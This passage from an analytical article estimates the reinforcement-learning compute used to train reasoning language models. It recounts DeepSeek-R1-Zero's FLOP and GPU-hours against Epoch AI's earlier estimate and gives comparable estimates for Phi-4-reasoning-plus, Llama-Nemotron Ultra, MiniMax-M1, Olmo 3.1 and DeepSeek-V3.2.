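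Unlike the sigmoid, this law has no ceiling, so it predicts that failures approach zero with enough compute. The missing ceiling probably reflects the short runs, which lasted about 100 steps, compared with 7,400 for Khatri and colleagues' largest run. The study's appendix gives an S-shaped alternative with a minimum failure rate, which also fits the data well.

### One run in different units

Suppose a developer trains an 8-billion-parameter policy for 1,000 steps. Each step uses 64 problems with 16 rollouts each, and the average rollout has 8,000 tokens. The trainer uses every rollout once, runs a reference model and doesn't recompute the old probabilities. The hardware is H200s at 10% utilization. Leaving out prompts and the part of attention that grows with context, the run looks like this in each unit:

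| Setup | Rollouts | FLOP for updates only | FLOP for all passes | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 1.02 million | 3.9 × 10²⁰ | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 1,840 |
| Rollouts twice as long | 1.02 million | 7.9 × 10²⁰ | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 3,680 |
| Policy twice as large | 1.02 million | 7.9 × 10²⁰ | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 3,680 |
| No reference model | 1.02 million | 3.9 × 10²⁰ | 5.2 × 10²⁰ | 1,470 |
| GB300s instead of H200s | 1.02 million | 3.9 × 10²⁰ | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 810 |
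| 20% utilization | 1.02 million | 3.9 × 10²⁰ | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 920 |

Every row has the same number of rollouts, even though the GPU-hours vary by a factor of more than four. Faster chips and better software change only the GPU-hours. Removing the reference model changes the full FLOP count but not the count for updates alone. In practice, doubling the rollout length would probably take more than 3,680 GPU-hours, because longer rollouts tend to lower utilization.

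The results of Khatri and colleagues' length experiment would therefore look different if plotted against the number of rollouts. The longer limit needed more GPU-hours to reach its midpoint partly because each rollout could take longer, and a count of rollouts would not show this.

Converting a published curve requires details that are easy to get wrong. In most of Khatri and colleagues' smaller runs, which used batches of 768 rollouts, the first 1,000 steps took about 1,500 GPU-hours, or about 510 rollouts per GPU-hour. Their largest run took 100,000 GPU-hours for 7,400 steps, with a batch size of 2,048. If that batch size also counts rollouts, the run generated about 150 rollouts per GPU-hour. But the paper describes it in one place as 2,048 *prompts*, which at 16 rollouts per prompt would be about 2,400 rollouts per GPU-hour. The two readings differ by a factor of 16, and the first is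 more likely because the paper elsewhere describes its larger batches as 2.5 times the usual size.

### Splitting compute between pretraining and RL

None of these curves include the compute used before RL, which makes large models look especially efficient. Khatri and colleagues also trained Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters. It outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute, but it started from a different, larger pretrained model. RL compute alone is the right measure for a developer who already has both pretrained models, but a developer starting from scratch has to decide how much compute to use for both pretraining and RL.

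*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* studies this decision with chess, where models can be small enough to train many times. Its models learned from records of human games, then from examples of reasoning written as sequences of moves, and finally through RL on chess puzzles. A rollout received a reward only if every move was correct. The RL experiments covered 36 combinations of model size and amount of pretraining, mostly with models of 20 million to 680 million parameters. The study's figures for RL compute include generation and the reference model.

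Most of the runs were too short to reveal a ceiling. The study therefore uses a straight line in the logarithm of RL compute, which approximates a short stretch of the sigmoid:

R = f(L_pt) + g(N, D) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is the share of puzzles solved on the first attempt, and C_ref is a fixed reference point of 10²⁰ FLOP. The first term gives the performance at that point, which depends on the pretraining loss L_pt, the model's error in predicting moves in human games. The second gives the improvement from each tenfold increase in RL compute. This slope depends mainly on the number of pretraining tokens D, and less on the number of parameters N. More pretraining therefore improves performance at a given amount of RL compute and makes it rise faster as that amount grows.

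To estimate the best split, the researchers combined this equation with one that predicts pretraining loss from N and D, and compared about 400 splits for each model size and total budget. As the budget grew, larger models became the best choice, and RL's best share of total compute rose from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for a 680-million-parameter one. The measured runs show the same trend, with RL's share rising from 5% to 32% along the line of best results for the 20-million-parameter model. At small budgets, the model was too weak for RL to work well, while at larger ones, further pretraining brought diminishing returns.

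This is decent evidence that the best RL share rises with the budget in this setting, but the exact percentages are less certain. A range of shares near the best split performs almost equally well. When the researchers left out all the runs of one model size and predicted them from the others, the typical error was 1.3–1.7 percentage points for the three smaller sizes but 4.8 for the largest. The best split also depends on the goal. When success meant solving a puzzle at least once in 16 attempts, RL helped the larger models little, and more pretraining was often the better use of compute.

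The trend may not extend to frontier models. Continuing the rise from 20% to 28% as a straight line on a logarithmic scale gives about 39% for a model with Beam's 23.4 billion active parameters, but the study's budgets end at 10²¹ FLOP, and Beam's pretraining alone took about 3,300 times as much. The equation also has no ceiling, so at large budgets it would keep predicting gains from RL that Khatri and colleagues' results suggest would level off.

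Chess differs from language in ways that affect the split. The chess models have a vocabulary of only 81 tokens, and every puzzle has one correct solution that a program can check. In the fitted pretraining law, the exponent for data is 0.68, compared with about 0.28 for language, so the part of the loss that more data can remove shrinks much faster. The best time to switch to RL depends on how quickly the returns from pretraining diminish, so there is little reason to expect the same percentages for language models. The researchers repeated part of the work with a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text. Lower pretraining loss again predicted better performance after RL, and more pretraining again made RL more effective. But this test used only one model size and did not estimate the best split.

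Even within the chess experiments, RL's share of compute would be much larger in GPU-hours than in FLOP. The study reports that 2,000 RL steps took about 160 H200-hours for the 50-million-parameter model. If every response had reached the limit of 3,072 tokens, the run would have used about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly 1% of what the hardware could have performed at peak speed. At that rate, and assuming pretraining ran at 20% utilization, an RL share of 20% in FLOP would be about 83% in GPU-hours. The study uses FLOP so that software efficiency doesn't affect the comparison. A developer with a fixed number of GPU-hours would probably do better with a smaller RL share than the FLOP figures suggest.

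## A worked reconstruction of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1 is a rare case in which outsiders who estimated the compute of an RL run could later find out how close they came. DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, and Epoch AI estimated its RL compute the same month. That September, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of DeepSeek's paper with a supplement that revealed the training cost for the first time, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

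R1-Zero is the simplest run to test because DeepSeek trained it from the base version of DeepSeek-V3 by RL alone, without first fine-tuning it on example answers. R1 went through several more stages. R1-Zero has the same architecture as V3, with 37 billion active parameters. Programs graded all of its rollouts, so there is no compute to count for a reward model or judge.

### Epoch AI's estimate

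The first version of DeepSeek's paper gave no token count, so Epoch AI built one from its parts:

8,000 steps × 1,024 questions × 64 rollouts × 4,000 tokens × 37 billion parameters × 8 FLOP ≈ 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP

Epoch AI read the number of steps and the average rollout length from graphs in the paper. The paper didn't give the number of questions per step or rollouts per question, so Epoch AI took both from an earlier DeepSeek model. It called these two values the biggest source of uncertainty and noted that 512 questions per step was also plausible, which would halve the result. Epoch AI's settings imply 524 million rollouts and about 2.1 trillion tokens, a seventh as many as V3 processed in pretraining.

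The 8 FLOP per parameter per token consist of 4 for generation and 4 for the backward pass. Epoch AI doubled the usual 2 for generation because of V3's compute-heavy attention, which requires as much arithmetic as the parameters do at a context of about 5,000 tokens. Epoch AI treated the average length of 4,000 tokens as close enough.

This adjustment is probably a little high for 4,000-token rollouts. The context averages 2,000 tokens over such a rollout, so attention would add about 40% rather than 100%, though variation in length would raise that figure.

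The 4 FLOP for training are too low because they leave out the trainer's forward pass for the first update on a set of rollouts. The trainer has to run its own because it can't reuse the generator's, and this raises the 8 FLOP to 10. Including the reference model raises the figure to 12, and if DeepSeek also recomputed the old probabilities, it is 14. Correcting this alone would have raised the estimate to between 9 × 10²³ and 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is further from the true value.

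Epoch AI also checked its estimate in two ways. Rollouts within a step can run in parallel, but the steps must run in sequence, so 8,000 steps of 4,000 tokens require generating about 32 million tokens one after another. At 50 tokens per second, this takes 7 to 8 days, which seemed feasible. Epoch AI then priced the 2 trillion tokens at the rates DeepSeek charged customers for V3's output. The total was $2.2 million at the original price and $600,000 at the discounted one, roughly in line with its estimate of $1 million for the hardware.

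Neither check could have revealed an error in the number of rollouts. The sequential time doesn't depend on how many rollouts run in parallel, and the price calculation started from the same 2 trillion tokens.

### What DeepSeek disclosed later

The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* says that R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 GPUs, or 101,000 GPU-hours. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) lists the H800's peak as 989 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit precision and 1,979 trillion in 8-bit. The most 16-bit arithmetic the hardware could have performed is therefore

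101,000 × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP

Epoch AI's estimate is 1.7 times this limit. Even if the whole run had used 8-bit arithmetic, it would have needed 85% utilization to reach the estimate, about twice what DeepSeek achieved in pretraining by the most generous measure. So the GPU-hours alone show that the estimate was much too high.

According to the revised paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), training lasted 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question. Rollouts were limited to 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and 65,536 after that. The trainer split each round of 8,192 rollouts into 16 mini-batches and used each mini-batch once, as in DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter run.

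A "step" is one mini-batch of 512 rollouts, not a full round of 8,192. The paper defines a step in a figure caption as "a single policy update operation", and the trainer makes one update per mini-batch. The 32 questions with 16 rollouts each also make 512. R1-Zero therefore generated 10,400 × 512 ≈ 5.3 million rollouts, in 650 rounds.

The hardware supports this reading. If each step had used 8,192 rollouts, the total would have been 85 million. At an average of 8,000 tokens, each of the 512 GPUs would have had to generate about 1,870 tokens per second for the entire 198 hours. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) gives 1,850 as the average for H800s that generate text in DeepSeek's service for customers, where the GPUs do nothing else. R1-Zero's GPUs also had to run the reference model and update the weights. With 512 rollouts per step, the required average is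 only 117 tokens per second. (The check is weaker if rollouts were shorter. At 4,000 tokens, the larger reading would still leave about half the time for other work.)

The number of passes over the training data that DeepSeek reports doesn't fit the size of the dataset it describes. DeepSeek reports that the 10,400 steps correspond to 1.6 passes. At 32 questions per step, the run used about 333,000 questions, counting repeats, which implies a dataset of 208,000. But the paper describes only about 88,000 reasoning problems, which would mean 3.8 passes. Perhaps R1-Zero's dataset was larger than the one in the paper. If the 1.6 passes and the 88,000 problems are both right, there were only about 2.3 million rollouts, and the FLOP count below is more than twice too high. If each step had 8,192 rollouts, the mismatch would be far larger, with about 60 passes over the 88,000 problems.

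### Recounting the operations

DeepSeek has not published a FLOP count for R1-Zero, so the figures below are calculated from its settings and an assumed average length. The trainer used every rollout once and the system ran a reference model, so d = 0 and E = r = 1 in the general formula. Because each round had 16 updates, the trainer also needed the old probabilities, which DeepSeek may have recomputed or taken from the generator. Assuming it recomputed them (k = 1), the total is 12 FLOP per parameter per token.

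If the average rollout had 8,000 tokens, the run generated 42.6 billion tokens, and

42.6 billion × 37 billion × 12 ≈ 1.9 × 10²² FLOP

The total would be 1.6 × 10²² without the recomputed probabilities, and 1.3 × 10²² if it included only generation and updates. Prompts add little, averaging 122 tokens for the math problems, 161 for the science questions and about 420 for the logic puzzles.

Attention adds more, because of V3's design. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) puts V3's training compute at about 250 billion FLOP per token with 4,096-token sequences. The 6ND rule gives 222 billion, and most of the difference is presumably attention. With 8,000-token rollouts, the difference would roughly double, to about 55 billion. During generation, the context would average 4,000 tokens and attention would add about 80%, bringing compute to 3.6 FLOP per parameter per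 token, close to Epoch AI's figure of 4. Including attention in every pass brings the total to about 16 FLOP per parameter per token, or 2.5 × 10²² FLOP for the run.

The average rollout length is the least certain input. DeepSeek graphs length over the run but doesn't state an overall average. From the graph in the first version of the paper, Epoch AI estimated that rollouts averaged about 4,000 tokens over roughly 8,000 steps, with length rising to about 8,000 tokens by the end. The revised paper describes a further jump in length at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the length limit. The second column of the table shows how long rollouts would have to be, on average, in the last 2,200 steps to produce each overall average, assuming they averaged 4,000 tokens before that. The FLOP counts use 12 FLOP per parameter per token and leave out attention.

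| Average tokens per rollout, whole run | Average needed in the last 2,200 steps | FLOP | Utilization (16-bit peak) | Share of V3's pretraining FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 4,000 | 9.5 × 10²¹ | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| 6,000 | 13,500 | 1.4 × 10²² | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 8,000 | 22,900 | 1.9 × 10²² | 5.2% | 0.6% |
| 12,000 | 41,800 | 2.8 × 10²² | 7.9% | 0.9% |
| 16,000 | 60,700 | 3.8 × 10²² | 10.5% | 1.2% |

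An average rollout length of 16,000 tokens is very unlikely, since almost every rollout after step 8,200 would have had to run close to the limit. Even 8,000 looks somewhat high, and the true average may be closer to 6,000. The original estimate of 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP is too high whatever the average length, because the total would be less than half of that even if every rollout had reached its limit and attention were included.

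### Utilization

At 8,000 tokens per rollout, R1-Zero used about 5% of the hardware's 16-bit peak, or 7% with attention included.

V3's pretraining is a good test of this method on DeepSeek's hardware. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that pretraining took 2.664 million H800-hours for 14.8 trillion tokens. At 250 billion FLOP per token, that is 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 39% of the 9.5 × 10²⁴ possible at the GPUs' peak speed. Zhao and colleagues measured 38.9%. The method is therefore accurate for pretraining, and a wrong peak speed doesn't explain R1-Zero's low utilization.

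Much of the gap probably comes from waiting for long rollouts. The run's 650 rounds averaged about 18 minutes each, and a round had only 16 rollouts per GPU. At 50 tokens per second, a rollout of 32,768 tokens takes 11 minutes, and one of 65,536 takes 22. Speculative decoding would have shortened the wait, but DeepSeek's system ran generation and training one after the other, so training updates couldn't use the GPUs' idle time.

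Epoch AI had considered low utilization but rejected it as unrealistic. It calculated that V3's pretraining ran at 23% utilization, measured against the 8-bit peak of a slower version of the H800, and that RL would have to run at around 5% to take as many GPU-hours as pretraining. By the same measure, R1-Zero ran at about 3.5% according to the recount. RL still took far fewer GPU-hours than pretraining because it needed far fewer operations than Epoch AI thought.

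The two mistakes partly canceled out. The FLOP estimate was about 32 times the recount, but Epoch AI converted it to hardware time using a pretraining utilization rate that was nearly 7 times too high for this run. The resulting cost estimate of $1 million was therefore only about 5 times the $202,000 that DeepSeek reports for R1-Zero. Both figures assume $2 per GPU-hour. The estimate of 7 to 8 days was very close to the actual 198 hours, or just over 8 days, but this was partly luck because it assumed 8,000 rounds of generation and DeepSeek ran only 650.

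### Where the error came from

Comparing the inputs one by one shows which of them mattered.

| Input | Epoch AI's estimate | Recount | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 8,000 | 10,400 | 1.3 times too low |
| Questions per step | 1,024 | 32 | 32 times too high |
| Rollouts per question | 64 | 16 | 4 times too high |
| Tokens per rollout | 4,000 | 8,000 (assumed) | 2 times too low |
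| FLOP per parameter per token | 8 | 12 | 1.5 times too low |

Epoch AI assumed 65,536 rollouts per step, 128 times the actual number of 512. Every other input was too low, which partly offset this error and reduced the total error to a factor of about 32.

The 65,536 comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which describes the RL run of a 7-billion-parameter math model. It says that DeepSeek sampled 64 outputs for each question and that "the training batch size is 1024". Epoch AI took the 1,024 to be the number of questions and multiplied it by 64. But in the revised R1 paper, DeepSeek uses "training batch size" for the number of outputs, describing 32 questions with 16 outputs each as a batch size of 512. If the term meant the same thing in the earlier paper, a batch of 1,024 was 16 questions with 64 outputs each, and Epoch AI counted the 64 outputs per question twice.

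This is an inference from comparing the two papers, because *DeepSeekMath* doesn't define the term, but the inference fits the numbers well. With 1,024 rollouts per step and everything else unchanged, Epoch AI's formula gives 9.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, about half of the recount at 8,000 tokens and almost identical to the recount at 4,000.

The formula's arithmetic was reasonable, and the error came from one ambiguous word. Epoch AI correctly identified the most uncertain inputs, but the only alternative it considered was 512 *questions*, so it allowed for an error of a factor of 2 when the actual error was a factor of 128. The batch size of Khatri and colleagues' largest run is ambiguous in the same way.

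A check on the number of rollouts would have helped more than the checks on time and price. Epoch AI's settings imply 8.2 million questions, counting repeats, so with about 88,000 problems, the policy would have gone through the dataset more than 90 times. DeepSeek hadn't yet published the dataset's size in January 2025, but even a rough guess at how many good problems a developer could collect would have made 1,024 new questions per step look doubtful.

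### Three shares for one run

R1-Zero's RL share depends heavily on which figures an outsider uses. V3's pretraining is the denominator in every row.

| Basis | R1-Zero | V3 pretraining | RL share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate | 6.1 × 10²³ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 19% |
| GPU-hours, as disclosed | 101,000 | 2,664,000 | 3.8% |
| FLOP, recounted at 8,000 tokens per rollout | 1.9 × 10²² | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.6% |

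The 19% figure is wrong, though Epoch AI was right that RL took much less compute than pretraining. The other two percentages are both valid but measure different things. DeepSeek reserved about 4% as much GPU time for R1-Zero as for pretraining, and performed about 0.6% as many operations. The two percentages differ by a factor of nearly 7 because the chips did much less arithmetic per hour during RL.

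The unit behind published shares isn't always clear. Khatri and colleagues describe 100,000 GPU-hours of RL as 3.75% of R1-Zero's "pre-training compute", which a reader could easily take for a share of FLOP. Lambert's share for R1, about 5%, is also based on GPU-hours. It is higher because it includes R1's later stages. He divides a total of 147,000 GPU-hours by V3's 2.8 million.

A later forecast, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, repeats the early estimate of 6 × 10²³ FLOP, describes it as about 20% of pretraining, and suggests R1 as a possible baseline for OpenAI's o1. It argues that RL for reasoning models was probably not many orders of magnitude below the largest training runs, which exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, and cites R1 as one of two models whose RL had used more than 10²³ FLOP. The recount puts R1-Zero at about a fifth of 10²³ FLOP.

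The recount increases how much room there was to scale up from R1-Zero's level. 10²⁶ FLOP is about 160 times the original estimate and about 5,000 times the recount. The gap is smaller in GPU-hours. Pretraining a model with 10²⁶ FLOP at V3's efficiency would take about 81 million H800-hours, roughly 800 times as many as DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. The recount doesn't tell us how much compute o1 used. Epoch AI points out that o1 is probably a larger model and that OpenAI's training may have been more or less efficient.

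## Estimates for other open-weight reasoning models

We could recount R1-Zero's compute because DeepSeek eventually published its steps, batch sizes and GPU-hours. Other developers have often published only some of these numbers. The same method still gives a useful estimate if we treat each missing number as a range and check the total operations against what the hardware could have performed.

### How to read a technical report

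1. Identify the run. A developer may describe an early checkpoint, several specialists or a later extension, and each has its own total.
2. Calculate the number of rollouts: steps × prompts per step × rollouts per prompt. Compare the number of problems this implies with the size of the dataset, because "batch size" can mean prompts or rollouts.
3. Find the mean rollout length over the whole run. The length limit gives only an upper bound.
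4. Find the active parameters and the passes per token (d, k, r and E in the general formula).
5. Find the size of any model that graded rollouts, how much it read and wrote, and whether the GPU total includes its hardware.
6. Find the GPU-hours and the type of chip, and calculate the FLOP at 5% to 30% utilization.
7. Compare the count from operations (steps 2 to 5) with the count from hardware (step 6).

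If both the operation count and the GPU-hours are available, dividing the operations by the peak number the hardware could perform in that time gives the implied utilization. A result far outside 5–30% probably means we have misread an input. If only the GPU-hours are available, we can estimate the number of tokens from them and check whether it is plausible. Any remaining disagreement is a fair measure of the uncertainty.

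Epoch AI labels its compute estimates "Confident", "Likely" or "Speculative" when it is 90% sure they are within a factor of 3, 10 or 31, respectively. A hardware estimate for RL can still be "Confident", because both ends of the 5–30% range are within a factor of 2.5 of its geometric mean, about 12%. Estimates from counting operations can be wrong by much more. The early estimate for R1-Zero was too high by a factor of about 32, just outside the "Speculative" band.

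Some papers disclose enough to calculate the compute per token but not the total. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), on an Nvidia model for math and code, describes steps with 128 prompts, 8 or 16 rollouts per prompt (1,024 or 2,048 rollouts per step), a single update and no KL penalty. The objective doesn't need old-policy probabilities either, so the compute is 8 FLOP per parameter per token. The total can't be calculated without the number of steps and the mean rollout length.

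The number of active parameters can also be a poor guide to compute when rollouts are very long. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that, at a context of a million tokens, the larger V4 model needs 27% as many FLOP per token as its predecessor V3.2, even though it has more active parameters. The difference comes from V4's more efficient attention.

### Phi-4-reasoning-plus

Microsoft fine-tuned Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, on reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini. The result was Phi-4-reasoning. A short RL stage on math problems then produced Phi-4-reasoning-plus. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) says that the released version comes from step 90, with 64 problems per step and eight rollouts per problem. Epoch AI took a mean length of 10,000 tokens from the middle of a graph and applied the pretraining rule:

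90 × 64 × 8 × 10,000 × 14 billion × 6 ≈ 3.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

The number of rollouts is consistent with Microsoft's description of the run, which covered about 6,000 problems with eight attempts at each. Microsoft's "global batch size of 64" therefore counts problems, since 90 steps of 64 problems is 5,760. If it counted rollouts, the total would be eight times smaller. A similar description in *DeepSeekMath* would probably have prevented the mistake in the R1-Zero estimate.

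Including generation raises the compute from 6 to 8 FLOP per parameter per token, or 5.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total. The run also had a KL penalty. In the objective as Microsoft prints it, the penalty compares the policy with the version that generated the rollouts, rather than with a separate frozen model. One extra forward pass could then supply both the old probabilities and the reference probabilities for the penalty, bringing the total to 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. With a separate reference model, the total would be 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, twice the published estimate.

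The mean rollout length is less certain than any of this. Rollouts could have up to 31,744 tokens, so the total can't exceed about 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, even with a separate reference model. The estimate also depends on where the run ends. Microsoft chose step 90 because it had the best score on a math benchmark, but its graphs continue to step 125. Counting all 125 steps adds 39%.

The RL stage is still small under any of these corrections. Epoch AI estimated that it used less than 0.01% of pretraining compute, and doubling the estimate leaves it below 0.02%. At 10% utilization, 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP would take about seven hours on the 32 H100s that Microsoft used.

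### Llama-Nemotron Ultra

Nvidia built Llama-Nemotron Ultra by compressing Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to 253 billion parameters, then training it further. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) says that RL for reasoning took about 140,000 H100-hours. The run used 576 GPUs, so it lasted about ten days. Epoch AI rounded an H100's peak to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit precision and assumed 30% utilization:

140,000 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 ≈ 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP

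The result is 5.0 × 10²² FLOP at 10% utilization and 2.5 × 10²² FLOP at 5%. Epoch AI acknowledged that utilization might differ in RL. Nvidia reported that the final settings achieved "> 90% utilization of the GPUs", but this figure comes from a section about memory and can't be the share of peak arithmetic. Treating it as that share would give 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

Nvidia does disclose the peak generation speed, which allows a better check. Each step had 72 prompts with 16 rollouts each. The rollouts came from 72 copies of the model, each on an eight-GPU server, so each server handled the 16 rollouts for one prompt. Nvidia gives the speed as "32 tokens/s/GPU/prompt", which most naturally means 32 tokens per second on each GPU. If the GPUs had done nothing but generate at that speed for all 140,000 GPU-hours, they would have produced 16 billion tokens.

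The 1,152 rollouts in each step split into two batches of 576, one for each of the two updates, so the trainer used every rollout once. The compute per token was therefore at most 12 FLOP per parameter, even if Nvidia recomputed the old probabilities and ran a reference model. At that rate, 16 billion tokens would take 4.9 × 10²² FLOP, a third of the published estimate.

The unit could also mean 32 tokens per second for each rollout, which is 64 per GPU. That doubles the limit to 9.8 × 10²² FLOP, still below 1.5 × 10²³. A third reading, 32 tokens per second on each GPU for each rollout, isn't physically plausible because every server would have to read its weights about 256 times per second, more than twice as fast as eight H100s can.

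Nvidia ran generation and training on the same GPUs, so some of their time also went to training. If the trainer's passes ran at 30% utilization, the run generated about 13 billion tokens under the first reading and 21 billion under the second. Total compute is then 3.9 × 10²² or 6.4 × 10²² FLOP, which is 8% or 13% overall utilization. These figures still assume peak generation speed and no waiting, so they are probably a little high. They fit the 10% estimate well but not the 30% one.

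Nvidia used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to judge whether each answer matched the correct one. This would add only about 5% to the total compute even if the model processed every rollout in full, and it may have processed only the final answers.

RL's share of compute depends heavily on which training it is compared with. Meta used about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B, and RL used about 0.13% as much, assuming 10% utilization. Nvidia trained the compressed model on another 153 billion tokens before fine-tuning. That training took 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP by the 6ND rule, and RL used about a fifth as much.

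Epoch AI cited two models, R1 and Llama-Nemotron Ultra, as having more than 10²³ FLOP of RL. After the recounts, neither seems to have reached that level. Epoch AI's argument about the scale of frontier RL may still be right about o1 and o3, but it can't be based on these two models.

### MiniMax-M1

*MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes a model from the Chinese company MiniMax with 45.9 billion active parameters. RL took three weeks on 512 H800s, or about 258,000 GPU-hours if the GPUs ran the whole time. The stated rental cost of $534,700 implies a price of $2.07 per GPU-hour, close to the $2 that DeepSeek uses, so the stated cost and running time are consistent. At 10% utilization, the run used 9.2 × 10²² FLOP. Utilization between 5% and 30% gives a range of 4.6 × 10²² to 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

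The number of tokens this represents depends on what MiniMax means by "16 rounds of off-policy updates per generation batch". If the trainer split each batch into 16 parts and used each part once, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero, E is 1. The run had no KL penalty, so with recomputed old probabilities the compute is 10 FLOP per parameter per token. If each round instead went through the entire batch, E is 16 and the compute is 100 FLOP per parameter per token. At 10% utilization, the run would have processed about 200 billion tokens in the first case and 20 billion in the second.

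Both numbers are feasible on this hardware, so the check rules out neither. The first reading seems more likely because it describes the more common design. The ambiguity doesn't affect the estimate from GPU-hours, but an estimate based on a rollout count could be off by a factor of ten.

Before RL, MiniMax continued the pretraining of an earlier model on 7.5 trillion tokens, which took 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6ND rule. At 10% utilization, RL used about 4% as much compute. The percentage is lower relative to total pretraining compute, which includes the earlier model's original pretraining.

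### Olmo 3.1 Think

*Olmo 3* gives the number of GPUs and days for each stage of training the 32-billion-parameter base model. The main stage took 9.5 days on 512 H100s and another 35 days on 1,024. Two shorter stages bring the total to 1.04 million GPU-hours.

The main stage shows how well the two counts can agree for pretraining. The 6ND rule gives 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP for 5.5 trillion tokens, which is 30% of what the hardware could do at peak in the stated time. The Allen Institute for AI measured 41% of peak while training ran at full speed. Most of the gap is downtime, since training on those tokens at the measured speed would have taken only 80% of the GPU-hours.

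After releasing the first reasoning model, the institute continued its best RL run for 21 days on 224 GPUs to make Olmo 3.1 Think. This extension took about 113,000 GPU-hours, or 11% of the base model's total. At 10% utilization, it used 4.0 × 10²² FLOP, or 3.6% of the base model's FLOP. The initial RL runs lasted about five days. If they also used 224 GPUs, RL took 140,000 GPU-hours in total, or 13% of the base model's GPU-hours.

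### DeepSeek-V3.2's 10%

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) says in its introduction that the *post-training* budget exceeds 10% of "the pre-training cost", and later says the same of the *RL* budget. These could be different quantities, because post-training also includes fine-tuning.

The estimate depends more on the unit, which is probably GPU-hours or their rental price, because the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* priced training at $2 per GPU-hour and *DeepSeek-V3.2* uses the same rate to estimate the cost of running the model. Ten percent of V3's 2.664 million pretraining hours is about 266,000 H800-hours, or $533,000. At 10% utilization, those hours amount to 9.5 × 10²² FLOP.

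If DeepSeek means 10% of pretraining *FLOP*, the budget is at least 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP, 3.5 times as much. At 10% utilization, this would take about 930,000 GPU-hours, or 35% of the GPU-hours used to pretrain V3.

The choice of denominator has a smaller effect. Extending V3's context took another 119,000 GPU-hours, and V3.2 received another 946 billion tokens of continued pretraining, which would take about 170,000 GPU-hours at V3's rate of 180,000 per trillion tokens. Including both raises the 10% figure from 266,000 to about 295,000 GPU-hours.

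It is also unclear which runs the budget covers. DeepSeek trained separate specialists for six domains, including mathematics, programming and search, each with large-scale RL. It used them to generate training data for the final model. The final model then went through thousands of RL steps. If the 10% covers only those final steps, DeepSeek's total RL compute for V3.2 was larger than the budget figure.

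DeepSeek's objective takes the old probabilities directly from the generator, so k is 0, and includes a KL penalty whose strength varies by domain. With a reference model, the total is 10 FLOP per parameter per token. At 10% utilization, the 266,000 GPU-hours would then correspond to about 260 billion tokens, roughly six times the recount for R1-Zero.

The 10% figure shouldn't be applied to V4. Pretraining the larger V4 model took about three times as many FLOP as pretraining V3, so the same percentage would mean a much larger RL stage. DeepSeek also merged V4's specialist models by distillation, without the final round of mixed RL it used for V3.2.

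### The estimates together

The table gives RL FLOP at 5% to 30% utilization, except for Phi-4-reasoning-plus and Llama-Nemotron Ultra, where other evidence narrows the range. The estimate for Reflection's Beam assumes that all 10,500 GPUs were GB300s and ran for the full four weeks.

| Model | Developer's figures | What the estimate lacks | RL GPU-hours | RL FLOP | Ratio to pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
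| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90 steps, 64 problems, 8 rollouts each | Exact mean length, training time | | 5–8 × 10¹⁹ | Under 0.02% of FLOP |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 140,000 H100-hours, generation speed | Steps, mean length | 140,000 | 4–6 × 10²² | 0.1–0.2% of Llama 3.1 405B's FLOP |
| MiniMax-M1 | 512 H800s for three weeks | Rollouts, mean length, grader size | 258,000 | 0.5–2.8 × 10²³ | 2–13% of FLOP in continued pretraining |
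| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | 224 GPUs for 21 extra days | Initial five days of RL | 113,000 | 0.2–1.2 × 10²³ | 11% of GPU-hours, 2–11% of FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Over 10% of pretraining cost | Unit, runs covered, tokens | Over 266,000, if cost means GPU-hours | At least 0.5–2.8 × 10²³ | Over 10% of cost |
| Beam | 10,500 GPUs for four weeks, over 100 million rollouts | Mean length | 7.1 million | 0.3–1.7 × 10²⁵ | 220% of GPU-hours |

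The ratios aren't directly comparable, because they use different units and different definitions of pretraining. Olmo's 11% and V3.2's 10% are probably the closest match, since both seem to be ratios of GPU time.

Beam's rollout count makes the bottom of the range look much more plausible than the top, and utilization below 5% is quite possible. At 8 FLOP per parameter per token, 5% utilization implies an average of about 150,000 tokens per rollout, and 30% implies over 900,000. These averages would be lower if the run had well over 100 million rollouts or if attention added much compute.

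### Which omissions matter most

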